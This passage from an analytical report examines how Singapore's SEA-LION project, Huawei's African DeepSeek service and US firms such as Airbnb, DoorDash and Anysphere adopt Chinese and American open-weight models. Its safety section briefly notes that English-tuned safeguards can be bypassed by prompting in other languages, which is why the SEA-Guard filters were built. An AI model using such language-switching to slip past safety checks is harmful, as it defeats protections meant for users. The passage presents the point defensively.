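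Two further reasons come from Alibaba and the press rather than AI Singapore. Alibaba stressed the extra translation and cross-language exercises in Qwen's post-training, which it said helped with informal speech that mixes English and local languages. Computer Weekly described the model as an alternative to "Western-centric" AI. That may appeal to some users, but Tjhi complained about Chinese models as much as American ones.

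### How does it score against the alternatives?

AI Singapore runs a public SEA-HELM leaderboard. A developer copied its overall scores in April 2026 for *gemma4 SEA*, a project that tests Google's newer models on the same benchmark. Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 was first with 60.82 points, consistent with Alibaba's claim that it led open models under 200 billion parameters. But Qwen3 Next, a larger Alibaba model that AI Singapore had not trained, scored almost the same, with 60.73. The Gemma-based version of SEA-LION was fourth with 59.84.

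The scores also show how much AI Singapore's training improved each base model.

| Base model | Base score | SEA-LION score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.97 | 43.47 (version 3) | 10.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.59 | 57.65 (version 3) | 8.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.62 | 49.86 (version 3) | 5.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.74 | 59.84 (version 4) | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 51.58 | 52.18 (version 4) | 0.60 |
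| Qwen3-32B | 58.60 | 60.82 (version 4) | 2.22 |

Before any regional training, Gemma 3 27B scored about a point higher than Qwen3-32B despite having fewer parameters. Qwen gained more from the training and finished about a point ahead. The scores therefore support using either model and don't show that AI Singapore needed a Chinese one. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored 55.85, below both of the much smaller models. AI Singapore hasn't said why version 4 has no Llama model, but weak results in the region's languages would be a good enough reason.

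Regional training improved the version 4 models much less than the version 3 models, because the newer base models were already better at Southeast Asian languages. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 3 had probably already been trained on the good public text in the better-resourced languages, and that unfamiliar text helped more. If the trend continues, AI Singapore's extra training will be most valuable for languages and subjects that the large developers neglect. The overall score might not reflect these improvements, since it covers only seven languages.

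Gaps of a point or less are weak evidence of which model is better. AI Singapore designs the benchmark and also builds models to do well on the skills it measures. An American model, GPT-4.1, judged the conversation test for the version 4 models. The ranking also goes out of date quickly. *gemma4 SEA* found that Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 82.43 on the benchmark's knowledge questions in six languages, against 79.44 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, with the widest gap in Burmese. Those results cover only part of SEA-HELM, so they can't be compared with the overall scores above, but they show that AI Singapore still had a competitive American base to choose from in 2026.

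The general explanation that adopters pick Chinese models because they are free, adaptable and good enough only partly fits this case. Qwen3 met all three conditions, but so did Google's Gemma 3. AI Singapore could use both, so adopting Qwen was closer to adding a supplier than replacing one. This was possible because adapting another base model was fairly cheap and both suppliers were willing to help. Google's engineers, for example, made AI Singapore's training steps for Gemma almost twice as fast.

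### What does AI Singapore still need from Alibaba?

The weights and the licence are secure, because AI Singapore has its own copy of Qwen3-32B under Apache 2.0. But it has listed the licence for its own 32-billion-parameter model inconsistently. The model's card on Ollama, a service for running models locally, lists "Qwen Terms of Service / Qwen Usage Policy", while its Hugging Face card lists Apache 2.0. The Ollama label may be a mistake, but a bank's lawyers would want the discrepancy resolved. The smaller Qwen-based models and version 4.5 carry the MIT licence.

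Qwen's licence terms are easier to work with than those of the American base models. AI Singapore says in its guide that it uses the MIT licence wherever it can, but warns that Meta's Llama 3 licence restricts some commercial uses and that Gemma versions may have other terms. A company selling a product built on SEA-LION therefore has fewer conditions to check if it picks a Qwen version. AI Singapore didn't list licensing among its reasons for choosing Qwen, though it would have been a sensible one.

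Users don't need Alibaba for hosting either. They can download the models from Hugging Face or Ollama, both American companies, and run them wherever they like. They do depend on Nvidia for hardware, but that is the same whichever base model they choose. AI Singapore's model card for version 4.5, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026), reports that the model needs about 51 GiB of chip memory in the set-up tested, and gives speeds on two Nvidia server chips, the H100 and H200.

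The tokenizer ties each version to its base model more closely than the licence does. A model's weights work only with the tokenizer used in training, so AI Singapore cannot copy its improvements from Qwen to Gemma and would have to repeat the training. It can reuse the text in SEA-Pile, the question-and-answer pairs, the benchmark and its staff's experience, as it already has with Gemma and Apertus. These are the assets it would need if Alibaba withdrew, and it owns them or has them in-house.

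Version 4.5, from May 2026, relies more heavily on Alibaba's models. AI Singapore began with Qwen3.6-27B and trained it by distillation from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, another Alibaba model, which has 397 billion parameters. The smaller model learned to match the probabilities that the larger one assigned to each possible next token. AI Singapore supplied the training examples, then merged the weights of several versions into one model. The model card describes the post-training as consisting "solely of distillation and model merging" and mentions no continued pre-training on regional text.

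The method also depends on Alibaba releasing the weights of its large models. AI Singapore could read all of the larger model's probabilities because it had the weights, whereas a company that sells access through an API usually reveals few or none. In November 2026 Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen without weights (The Business Times, *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*, 2026). AI Singapore can keep using the older model, and it could distil from another developer's open model. Gemma also remains in use, since Hugging Face lists a small Gemma-based model in version 4.5.

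Without Alibaba, AI Singapore would lose technical support and future Qwen releases, but it could build its next models on Gemma or Apertus if it repeated some training. Losing every foreign supplier of open weights would be far more serious, because AI Singapore has not trained its own base models since SEA-LION version 1, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. Apertus offers some protection, because its Swiss developers also publish their training data and methods. In the model card *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT*, AI Singapore calls its Apertus-based version "a fully open model" and says it has released its own post-training data too. But at 8 billion parameters, this version is much smaller than the main ones built on Qwen and Gemma.

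### Who is responsible for safety?

The model cards for the Qwen-based models include the warning "The model has not been aligned for safety." AI Singapore tells developers and users to carry out their own safety fine-tuning, and says that it has not tested how the models withstand prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. The models may still refuse some requests, since some of Alibaba's safety training may survive in them. But AI Singapore does not know how well that training has lasted, and has added none of its own that it is prepared to vouch for.

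IMDA, by contrast, lists "Safe" among SEA-LION's core capabilities and describes the models as "Safety-tuned for SEA context". It may be referring to other versions, or to the separate filter described below. An agency choosing a model should rely on the model card, because it covers the exact files the agency would download.

To address the problem, AI Singapore built SEA-Guard, a set of models that check text or images for harmful content. Pereira told GovInsider that developers tune most global models for safety in English, so people can sometimes get around the safeguards by asking in another language. SEA-Guard is trained to recognise what counts as toxic or dangerous in Southeast Asian languages and contexts. AI Singapore built two of the filters on Qwen-based SEA-LION models, one on a Llama-based model and one on Gemma 3. An organisation could check a Qwen model's answers with a filter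 from a different model family, which would be less likely to have the same weaknesses.

### Who uses SEA-LION?

AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* names several organisations, including UN Women, the Singaporean women's rights group AWARE, and the National Institute of Education, which trains the country's teachers. Good Bards, a company with business customers in the region, uses the models in its products. The page describes Talking Justice, a multilingual system for handling grievances, as a proof of concept awaiting deployment. Thian reports that SEA-LION has helped migrant workers in Thailand understand the law across borders and resolve disputes, but gives no number of users.

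These accounts show interest in SEA-LION, but they don't show that the organisations depend on Qwen, because they rarely identify the version in use. Download counts on Hugging Face are modest. In August 2026 its list showed about 1,320 downloads for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version and 1,260 for the main Gemma version, so neither had a clear lead. The counts also vary widely. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had about 2,900 downloads in that list, but 10,141 on its own page in another month.

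Pereira says his team also works with companies and governments on "offspring models" of SEA-LION for languages with little available text. A ministry that adopted one based on a Qwen version of SEA-LION would have to read the model cards for all three models to learn which licence terms and limitations applied.

### What do Singapore's officials say about relying on foreign models?

Pereira and IMDA publicly treat foreign base models as a practical starting point. Pereira said that SEA-LION should "find its own place within the AI architecture" instead of reinventing what others had built, and that no single model would suit every purpose. IMDA openly names the American and Chinese models that SEA-LION uses. It argues that regional training corrects for the bias of models trained mainly on Western or Chinese data, so it cares less about which country a base model comes from than about what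 AI Singapore adds.

Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, spoke at the SEA-LION Summit on 28 November 2025, four days after Alibaba's announcement. He said that SEA-LION was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" and called it a base model grounded in the region (*Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). He talked mostly about training people and getting businesses to use AI, and said more than 200 teams had registered for a contest to build applications with models such as SEA-LION. He did not mention Alibaba, Google or Meta, or say what Singapore would do if they stopped releasing weights.

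## What does Huawei supply when it sells DeepSeek in Africa?

Huawei mainly offers African companies metered access to DeepSeek models that run on Huawei's own computers, along with support and other cloud services, whereas AI Singapore has its own copies of Qwen's weights. Huawei's terms, technical documents and price lists describe the service more precisely than its announcements do, and in late October 2026 they still placed the computers in Hong Kong, not in Africa. Much less is known about who uses the service. Huawei has promoted DeepSeek in South Africa since May 2025, but neither of its two main announcements there names an African organisation that uses DeepSeek through its cloud.

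### What is on sale

The Stanford brief cites two press items for its sentence about Huawei. One is an October 2025 Bloomberg feature on DeepSeek's spread in Africa. The other, *Huawei Cloud + DeepSeek set to transform SA organisations* (2025), ran on the South African technology news site ITWeb but came from Huawei's press office, and it describes a workshop in Johannesburg. It is good evidence that Huawei markets DeepSeek in South Africa, but weak evidence that organisations there use it.

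At the workshop, Calvin Huang of Huawei Cloud South Africa described three ways a customer could use DeepSeek's R1 model: writing better prompts, fine-tuning the model, or connecting it to the customer's own documents. In the last method, called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the documents for relevant passages and adds them to each question. The rest of the package Huawei offered was its own, including a database for storing the documents, a tool that turns ordinary questions into database queries, and another that makes talking avatars.

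A year later Huawei launched a simpler product in South Africa. ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud introduces MaaS to SA developers* (2026), again a press-office text, describes "Model as a Service", which offers DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai's GLM. Customers pay for each token and don't have to invest in servers. By the autumn, Huawei Cloud's catalogue, *Viewing a Built-in Model in Model Square*, listed three DeepSeek models: V4-Pro, the flagship; V4-Flash, which is smaller and cheaper; and V4.1-Flash, which can also interpret images. R1 was no longer listed. The catalogue gives Chinese and English as the supported languages for every model, so a Kenyan bank that wanted a Swahili assistant would have to test their Swahili itself.

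ADF Magazine (2025), which the US military's Africa Command publishes, says Huawei "partnered" with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, to make the offer. Huawei would not have needed a partnership, because a permissive licence lets any company sell access to the model. Either way, the customer's contract is with Huawei. Huawei Cloud's *MaaS Service Agreement History Version* (2026), which contains the terms of May 2026, gives no warranty for other developers' models and leaves disputes about them to the customer and the developer.

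### Where the model runs

Huawei has data centres in Africa. Huawei Cloud lists three availability zones in Johannesburg and one in Cairo, and customers can keep files, databases and ordinary applications there. But the technical documentation that Huawei Cloud (2026) updated on 31 October says that the API for its language models works only in the Hong Kong region. The May terms are broader. They say that Huawei will process prompts and answers "in the People's Republic of China", without limiting this to Hong Kong. (Huawei keeps these terms in an archive of past versions, so a newer text may now apply.)

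The May 2026 announcement refers to "the localisation of token AI" in South Africa. Given the documentation, this can only mean local sales, training and support, unless a customer has negotiated something different. Huawei (2026) said in April that it had introduced its AI computing service in Hong Kong, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore in 2025, and named no African location. In June it was still only considering whether to put its Ascend AI chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026).

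The service runs on Huawei's own chips. Huawei Cloud's product page, *Instant Access to Best-in-Class Models, All in One Place*, says the service is powered by CloudMatrix, Huawei's system for linking large numbers of Ascend chips. A South African customer therefore rents Chinese chips more than 10,000 kilometres away. The distance adds at least a tenth of a second to each reply, which hardly matters in a written chat but could be annoying in a phone conversation.

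A company could use retrieval-augmented generation and keep its documents in Johannesburg, but the passages retrieved for each question would still travel to Hong Kong. Huawei promises in the May terms not to store this content, to delete it as soon as the model has answered, and not to train models on it, except where laws and regulations require otherwise. A customer has no practical way to check the deletion. The terms also make the customer responsible for complying with rules on sending data abroad. South Africa's data-protection law restricts such transfers, so a hospital or ministry would need legal advice before putting patients' or citizens' details into a prompt.

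Huawei Cloud's *MaaS Service Agreement* requires customers outside Hong Kong to be enterprises and limits them to "internal corporate use", such as processing company documents or helping staff. The 11 May version also banned them from passing the model's outputs to anyone else. Huawei dropped that ban two weeks later but kept the internal-use clause, so a start-up that wanted to build a public chatbot on the service would be wise to get written permission.

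Large customers can avoid some of these limits because the terms allow separate agreements. Huawei also builds AI data centres, so it could install DeepSeek on servers in a customer's own building. That would keep the data in the country, but the customer would depend on Huawei for hardware and repairs.

### What it costs

In October 2025, Huawei Cloud's *ModelArts Studio (MaaS) Text Dialog Model* listed DeepSeek-V3.1 at about $0.54 per million input tokens and $1.62 per million output tokens. In Huawei's example, a customer that sent the model 3 million tokens and received 7 million back, several thousand pages of text in total, would pay $12.94.

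Huang told the 2026 workshop that Huawei's models cost less than a tenth as much as closed ones, a saving of more than 90 percent. The same announcement says that switching would cut a developer's costs by up to 60 percent. The smaller figure may include costs other than tokens, but Huawei doesn't explain the difference.

DeepSeek's prices make a large saving plausible. When V4-Pro came out in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, against $30 for OpenAI and $25 for Anthropic. But low prices can change quickly. By August DeepSeek was charging $0.87 for V4-Pro. Fortune (2026) reported that it then raised the price to $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times. It published the new rates three days before they took effect. A start-up that had budgeted for the old rate would have had to pay more than four times as much at peak hours or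 move to another provider. Moving may not have saved much, because Doubleword, an independent host, also charges $3.96 for immediate answers and $1.98 for work that can wait a day (*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*).

Expert help costs far more than tokens. Huawei Cloud's *Billing* page lists its basic package for developing a model for a particular use at $70,000 in Africa and $50,000 in most of Asia and Latin America. The standard package costs $130,000 in Africa and $90,000 in those other regions. At the 2025 price, $70,000 would buy about 43 billion tokens of DeepSeek's output, more than most companies would use in years. Huawei includes basic technical support in its cloud contract and charges for higher levels, according to Huawei Cloud's *Legal Clauses*. Services around the model therefore probably account for most of the money and most of the continuing relationship.

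### Who has bought it?

The three customer success stories in the 2025 announcement are all about Chinese companies: the start-ups SiliconFlow and SiliconStorm, and the travel company China Travel International. According to the 2026 announcement, more than 60 developers came to the workshop, including some from the mobile operator Vodacom, the technology companies Altron and Inzalo, and SITA, the agency that runs the South African government's IT. The announcement calls them customers and partners of Huawei. They may well have tried DeepSeek at the workshop, but their attendance doesn't show that they adopted it.

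Huawei Cloud has African customers. Rain, a South African mobile operator, moved its cloud to Huawei and reported lower operating costs and faster data queries, according to Bannier (2026), in *Rain shifts its cloud to Huawei*. Those results might lead a company to trust Huawei with more work, but they don't show that Rain uses DeepSeek. The health start-up Unu Health demonstrated its AI tools at a Huawei press event in June 2025, but Tredger (2025), in *Delayed roll-out of public cloud was strategic, says Huawei*, doesn't say which models it uses or where they run. A Chinese company helped to build a "digital human" for the exhibition hall of Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI firms expand South-South local language model cooperation* (2026), but this doesn't establish any use of DeepSeek either.

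There is better evidence that Africans use DeepSeek by other routes. ADF Magazine reports that Kenyan start-ups use DeepSeek or Qwen to analyse economic data and assess investment risks, though it names none of them. The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a Microsoft report suggesting that free, downloadable models have sped up adoption in parts of Africa. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek for users but also sells access to DeepSeek's models, so its interests are mixed. None of these users needed to deal with Huawei, because they can use DeepSeek's free app, pay for its API, or download the weights.

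It is fair to worry that DeepSeek's own app and API store user data on servers that the Chinese government can access, but that worry doesn't apply to a downloaded copy. Several critics don't make this distinction. ADF Magazine, for example, says that anyone using DeepSeek has their chat history and location stored on such servers.

ADF Magazine reports that James Ong'ang'a, founder of the Kenyan education company LoHo Learning, told Bloomberg he avoided DeepSeek for this reason. For teaching children, he preferred "Western open-source models deployed on edge devices", which run on equipment in the classroom or nearby. A DeepSeek model run that way would protect pupils' data just as well, though he may have other reasons to prefer a Western model, such as its answers on political topics.

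### Why the offer appeals

For bigger users, a shortage of computing power better explains why they would go to Huawei rather than directly to DeepSeek. Low prices are part of the appeal, but they don't explain that choice. Soon after R1's release, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that African financial start-ups could build on it, but called it no "magic pill" because running and adapting such models takes high-performance computers that the continent largely lacks. ADF Magazine counts 49 AI data centres in South Africa, 18 in Kenya and 16 in Nigeria, but these are probably counts of all data centres, few of which could host a model like V4-Pro.

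Huawei's salespeople mainly pitch DeepSeek as an answer to the shortage of computing power. Diego Han, who manages Huawei's partnerships in southern Africa, told the South African site IT-Online that companies used to have to "spend a lot of money to buy infrastructure, or embrace the cloud". With DeepSeek, he said, they found they could run efficient models with less computing. That is true, but a more efficient model is also easier for companies to run on their own hardware, which is a reason not to rent from Huawei.

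Huawei also has an advantage over DeepSeek and small American hosts because it already supplies much of what its customers use. It opened its South African cloud region in 2019 and told Tredger that the business had since grown more than sixteenfold. It ranks itself among the country's top three cloud providers, alongside Microsoft and Google, but that ranking leaves out Amazon. Local telecoms companies have built its infrastructure into the services they sell. ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud showcases cloud, AI technology leadership* (2025) also lists local technical support and training as attractions. A company with two engineers may value that support more than a slightly better model.

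By late 2026 Huawei was trying to reach smaller customers through the same telecoms companies. At a meeting in Cape Town, it encouraged more than 50 executives and specialists to consider selling AI services to homes and businesses along with internet connections (Russo, *Huawei targets Africa's AI services market*, 2026). Safaricom and other companies described their experience of selling more than connectivity. An analyst from the research firm Omdia said at another Huawei event in Cape Town that Africa's use of generative AI was below the global average (ITWeb, *Huawei unveils a blueprint for sustainable AI data centres in Africa*, 2026). If operators start to resell AI, many small businesses could end up using DeepSeek, or another model, without having chosen it.

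Chinese financing matters less directly. The Star notes that China has long funded fibre networks, data centres and telecoms equipment in Africa, and these projects make Huawei a familiar supplier. But customers can pay for DeepSeek by the token without borrowing, and a network loan doesn't oblige anyone to use the model.

### Three customers with the same model

Suppose three insurers in Nairobi all use DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help staff with claims. The first downloads the weights and runs them in its own building. The second rents the model from Microsoft, which hosts it on its Azure cloud and promises "no third-party dependencies" in its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* listing. The third buys tokens from Huawei.

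The first insurer has the hardest start, because it needs a server with about eight of Nvidia's best chips and people who can look after it. The original V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware. Even at four bits per parameter, the model takes up 800 GB. The insurer could settle for V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and carries the MIT licence, according to a guide to running the model by Vultr, an American cloud company. At four bits per parameter, V4-Flash takes up about 142 GB.

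The table shows what each insurer would have to replace if it left its current supplier. The first insurer would have to replace the company that sold it the chips.

| Layer | Runs V4-Pro itself | Rents it from Microsoft | Buys tokens from Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing; it has a copy | Nothing; the same weights are available elsewhere | Nothing; the same weights are available elsewhere |
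| Hosting | Nothing | A new host, or its own servers | A new host, or its own servers |
| Chips | Nothing at first; later it needs another maker for spares and expansion | Nothing; the new host supplies them | Nothing; the new host supplies them |
| Application | Nothing until it changes chips | The connection to the model, followed by tests | The connection to the model, followed by tests |
| Documents and databases | Nothing | Whatever it keeps in Microsoft's cloud | Whatever it keeps in Huawei's cloud |
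| Support | Help with the chips and their software | Microsoft's support | Huawei's support |

The second and third columns are almost the same. An insurer that buys only tokens can leave Huawei about as easily as it can leave Microsoft. Huawei says in its announcement that a developer can switch from a closed model to its service in five minutes, because the service accepts OpenAI's request format. This also makes it easy to move to another host that accepts that format, although a careful company would spend days testing the new service before relying on it.

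The two differ in which government's orders the host has to obey, the American government's for Microsoft and the Chinese government's for Huawei. Moving to an American host doesn't necessarily bring data closer to the customer's country. Google Cloud, for instance, processes requests to its hosted version of DeepSeek-V3.2 in the United States. Of the three insurers, only the first can be sure that its prompts stay in Kenya.

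The hosts also decide how long a model stays available. Huawei's terms let it remove a model for legal or business reasons and tell customers "within a reasonable time frame afterward". When R1 left the catalogue, an insurer that had tuned its prompts to it would have had to adapt to a newer model or find a host that still ran R1.

Suppose the third insurer had instead bought the 2025 package. Its documents would be stored in Huawei's database, its managers would ask questions through Huawei's query tool, and Huawei's consultants would have built the system for $130,000. The model would still be the easy part to replace. To leave Huawei, the insurer would also have to export and reorganise its documents, rebuild the query tool and find new consultants, which could take months. If its telecoms provider had sold it the whole package, it might have to renegotiate that contract too. The insurer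 would face these obstacles even if the package used a Meta model.

The first insurer's weak point is its chips, though it is not completely tied to one maker. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* describes a test of the smaller V4 model on eight of Huawei's Ascend chips, in which every request succeeded. The test allowed only four requests at a time, so it shows that the model works on Ascend chips but not how well it would serve a busy company. An insurer that could no longer buy from Nvidia could switch to Huawei's chips, but it would need new hardware and engineers who knew Huawei's software.

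### Diplomacy and standards

Chinese diplomacy supports offers like Huawei's. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Beijing has used the Forum on China–Africa Cooperation, its main regular meeting with African governments, to present shared open models and help with AI infrastructure as tools for joint development. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, which was founded in July 2026. Before it was founded, Global Voices' *DeepSeek and the digital battleground* (2025) argued that it could shift regional power in China's favour.

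South Africa shows how such diplomacy can lead to a supplier. Its science ministry signed a letter of intent with Huawei in 2025 covering cloud computing, AI, networks and training. The minister, Blade Nzimande, met the company again around the time of Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026, shortly after talks with his Chinese counterpart (South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei*). The letter isn't a contract and doesn't commit South Africa to DeepSeek.

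According to Global Voices, some analysts believe that countries in Africa and Asia that depend on Chinese technology will also come to depend on Chinese standards and data flows, and that this will weaken American and European influence. The argument is strongest for physical networks, because new equipment has to work with installed equipment and engineers get used to one maker's tools. The United States has spent years removing Huawei equipment from its own networks. Huawei is also trying to shape what African countries build next. In November 2026 it released a white paper with a framework for designing and building AI data centres on the continent.

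The argument is much weaker for the models themselves. The interface that Huawei advertises in South Africa follows OpenAI's format, so in this respect DeepSeek comes with an American standard. The model also runs on both Chinese and American chips, and Microsoft and Google sell access to it. A government could use DeepSeek for years without adopting any Chinese technical standard, as long as it kept the choice of hosting separate from the choice of model.

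African users already seem to mix suppliers. Huawei ranks itself beside two American companies in South Africa's cloud market, and The Star reports that both DeepSeek and OpenAI are gaining users across the continent. In Kenya, some start-ups choose between two Chinese models, while Ong'ang'a prefers Western ones. This evidence is scattered and doesn't show how often a single company uses several suppliers, but it suggests that the continent isn't moving towards only Chinese or only Western technology. American companies also depend on Africa. They increasingly use African labour and resources to develop their AI, according to *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*.

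A country that mixes foreign suppliers still depends on foreigners. ADF Magazine reports that Sidney Essendi, an AI strategist in Kenya, wrote that without investment his country "risks becoming AI-dependent instead of AI-driven". He worried that foreign providers could interrupt their service for their own reasons. Open weights would reduce that risk only if someone in Kenya had the servers and staff to run them.

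## Why do American companies run Chinese models?

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, all build on Chinese open-weight models. They also use American models and, like AI Singapore, had a choice. They cite price, speed and performance as their reasons. Chinese models are much cheaper than the leading closed American ones, but much of the saving comes from using open weights or a smaller model, and American developers offer both. The case for choosing a Chinese model specifically is strongest for Anysphere, which needed a very capable base for its own product.

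Most of what outsiders know about the three companies comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and to DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

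Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees call these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The committees picked companies whose use of Chinese models was already public, so firms that keep quiet about it are missing. The companies' answers may also understate how much they depend on Chinese models, because a company under investigation has good reason to play this down.

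### Airbnb: fast and cheap customer support

Airbnb gave all its English-speaking American users an AI customer service agent in May 2025. That October its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the agent used 13 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Lung (2025), in *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app*). He said Airbnb was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "very good" and "also fast and cheap". Airbnb also used OpenAI's latest models, he said, but not much in production, "because there are faster and cheaper models".

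Chesky seemed to be on good terms with OpenAI. He is a close friend of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had advised the company on letting other firms' apps run inside ChatGPT.

Reports of the interview tended to oversimplify Airbnb's choice. The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) said that Airbnb favoured Qwen over ChatGPT. In their April letter, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the China committee said Airbnb relied on Qwen "over American alternatives". That is fair for OpenAI's newest models, but Airbnb's agent also used Google's models. In May 2026 Chesky added that Airbnb ran American open models too (Lung, *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*).

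By November 2026 Airbnb was using a customised version of Qwen in an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another version, which Airbnb had fine-tuned, summarised roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb runs both on an American provider's servers. It told the committees that it has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them.

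Speed matters in customer support because a customer is waiting, and an agent that uses several models may have to run them one after another. A small model does fewer calculations per token, so it usually answers sooner. A company that has the weights can also choose the model's size and the chips it runs on. Airbnb said in October 2025 that an update that let customers change or cancel bookings within the chat had cut the average time to resolve a request from nearly three hours to six seconds. The update also reduced the number of users who needed a human by 15 percent. Other models could also have handled these changes and cancellations, so the gains reflect the value of a working agent and don't measure how much Qwen contributed.

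Customisation is a likely reason for using open weights to write summaries. Airbnb has many past support cases, and a fairly small model trained on good examples can learn the company's summary format without long instructions in every prompt. Some closed-model developers also offer fine-tuning, but the customer can't take the resulting model elsewhere.

Chesky's defence is mostly right. "We are not providing data to any Chinese companies," he told Bloomberg in May, and the committees later accepted that hosting Qwen on American servers makes it much less likely that customers' data will reach China. He also said that "an open-source model does not have access to data", which slightly overstates the case, since the company that runs the servers may be able to see what guests write.

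Airbnb has expanded the agent since the investigation began. It now works in more than 50 languages and resolved about 40 percent of customer service issues without staff in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Airbnb三季度营收49亿美元同比增19%，新增120亿美元回购授权* (2026). Bloomberg had reported in May that the agent could handle 70 percent of tickets, but that figure probably measures something different. Customer service costs per booking fell by more than 17 percent over the year. Airbnb plans to start offering customers an AI travel agent in the first half of 2027. It may also invest in an AI laboratory that Chesky has founded, according to Dina's *Airbnb can buy into Chesky’s AI lab as revenue grows 19%* (2026). The laboratory could one day give Airbnb another source of models.

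### DoorDash: a cheap model for the easy work

DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses both Chinese and American models to check its programmers' code changes for mistakes. Its co-founder Andy Fang wrote on X on 6 July 2026 that the company's AI code reviewer sent simpler work to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. He said this let DoorDash introduce open-weight models without lowering the quality of its code.

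The company's research team reported the same day that the pair had done better on DashBench, its internal test, than the set-up it was then using, at lower cost. HaystackID's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test* describes the older set-up as a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. (The news site Quartz (2026) gives a slightly different version, in which Kimi and Fable 5 each beat the older models.)

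DoorDash changed both models at once, so if the test compared the two pairs, it shows that the new combination is better but not that Kimi caused the improvement. Fable 5 may have raised the quality while Kimi lowered the cost. A useful comparison would keep Fable 5 for the hard work and try several cheap models for the rest, including small American ones. In July, the committees requested something close to this, DoorDash's results for Kimi against American and other non-Chinese models.

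DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It said it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families (groups of related models) in what it called a "non-trivial" way.

DoorDash counted a model family as non-trivial if it had cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. At an assumed $3 an hour per rented AI chip, $5,000 pays for an eight-chip server for about nine days. All 25 families together could have cost as little as $125,000, though the total could also be far higher. The figure is good evidence that DoorDash's engineers use many Chinese models, but it shows little about how much of the business relies on them.

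A company that tries this many models is probably comparing suppliers rather than committing to one. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a letter to DoorDash in which the chairmen listed competitive capabilities, lower costs, customisation and "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" as reasons for an American company to use Chinese open-weight models. DoorDash can use Kimi to rely less on Anthropic while still buying Anthropic's model for difficult work.

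DoorDash replied to the letter that it looked forward to discussing how it used AI "safely and responsibly", including American frontier models and open-weight ones. Like Airbnb, it told the committees that it had not paid any Chinese model developer and had no commercial agreement with one.

### Anysphere: a product built on Kimi

Anysphere built one of its products on a Chinese model. On 19 March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model for Cursor, which it said performed comparably to top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, and the chairmen's letter identifies the version as Kimi K2.5. According to the House report, the base model became publicly known only after an independent developer identified it.

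Starting from Kimi saved Anysphere from training its own base model, the most expensive part of the work. The company could instead spend its money on further training for the tasks its customers care about, such as finding the right file, editing it and running the tests. Training a comparable base model would have taken far more chips and a lot of time, and it might have failed.

Anysphere also had reason to want its own model because OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply models to Cursor's users, sell coding tools that compete with Cursor. They could raise their prices or keep their best features for their own products. Composer 2 gave Anysphere a model to offer that neither company could withdraw. Anysphere did not give this reason. It is an inference from the company's market, but it matches the chairmen's point about alternatives to a few proprietary providers.

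The Wire China reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya moved his company's work from Amazon's Bedrock to Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 model because it was "way more performant". Bedrock hosts many developers' models, so it is unclear which one he was comparing with Kimi K2. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a tool for customising open models, including eight versions of Qwen.

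### How much does a Chinese model save?

Chinese laboratories charge far less for their high-end products than foreign competitors do, as Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, puts it. Airbnb's volumes give an idea of how much that could be worth to a large company. Airbnb has not published the length of its conversations or its computing bill, so the following example uses assumptions in place of both:

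- A month has 30 days, which makes 2.4 million assistant interactions and 7.5 million summaries.
- For each interaction, the model reads 3,000 tokens (the conversation, the booking and the relevant rules) and writes 300.
- For each summary, it reads 5,000 tokens and writes 200.
- Output prices are the list prices that Fortune reported in April 2026 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and for OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models.
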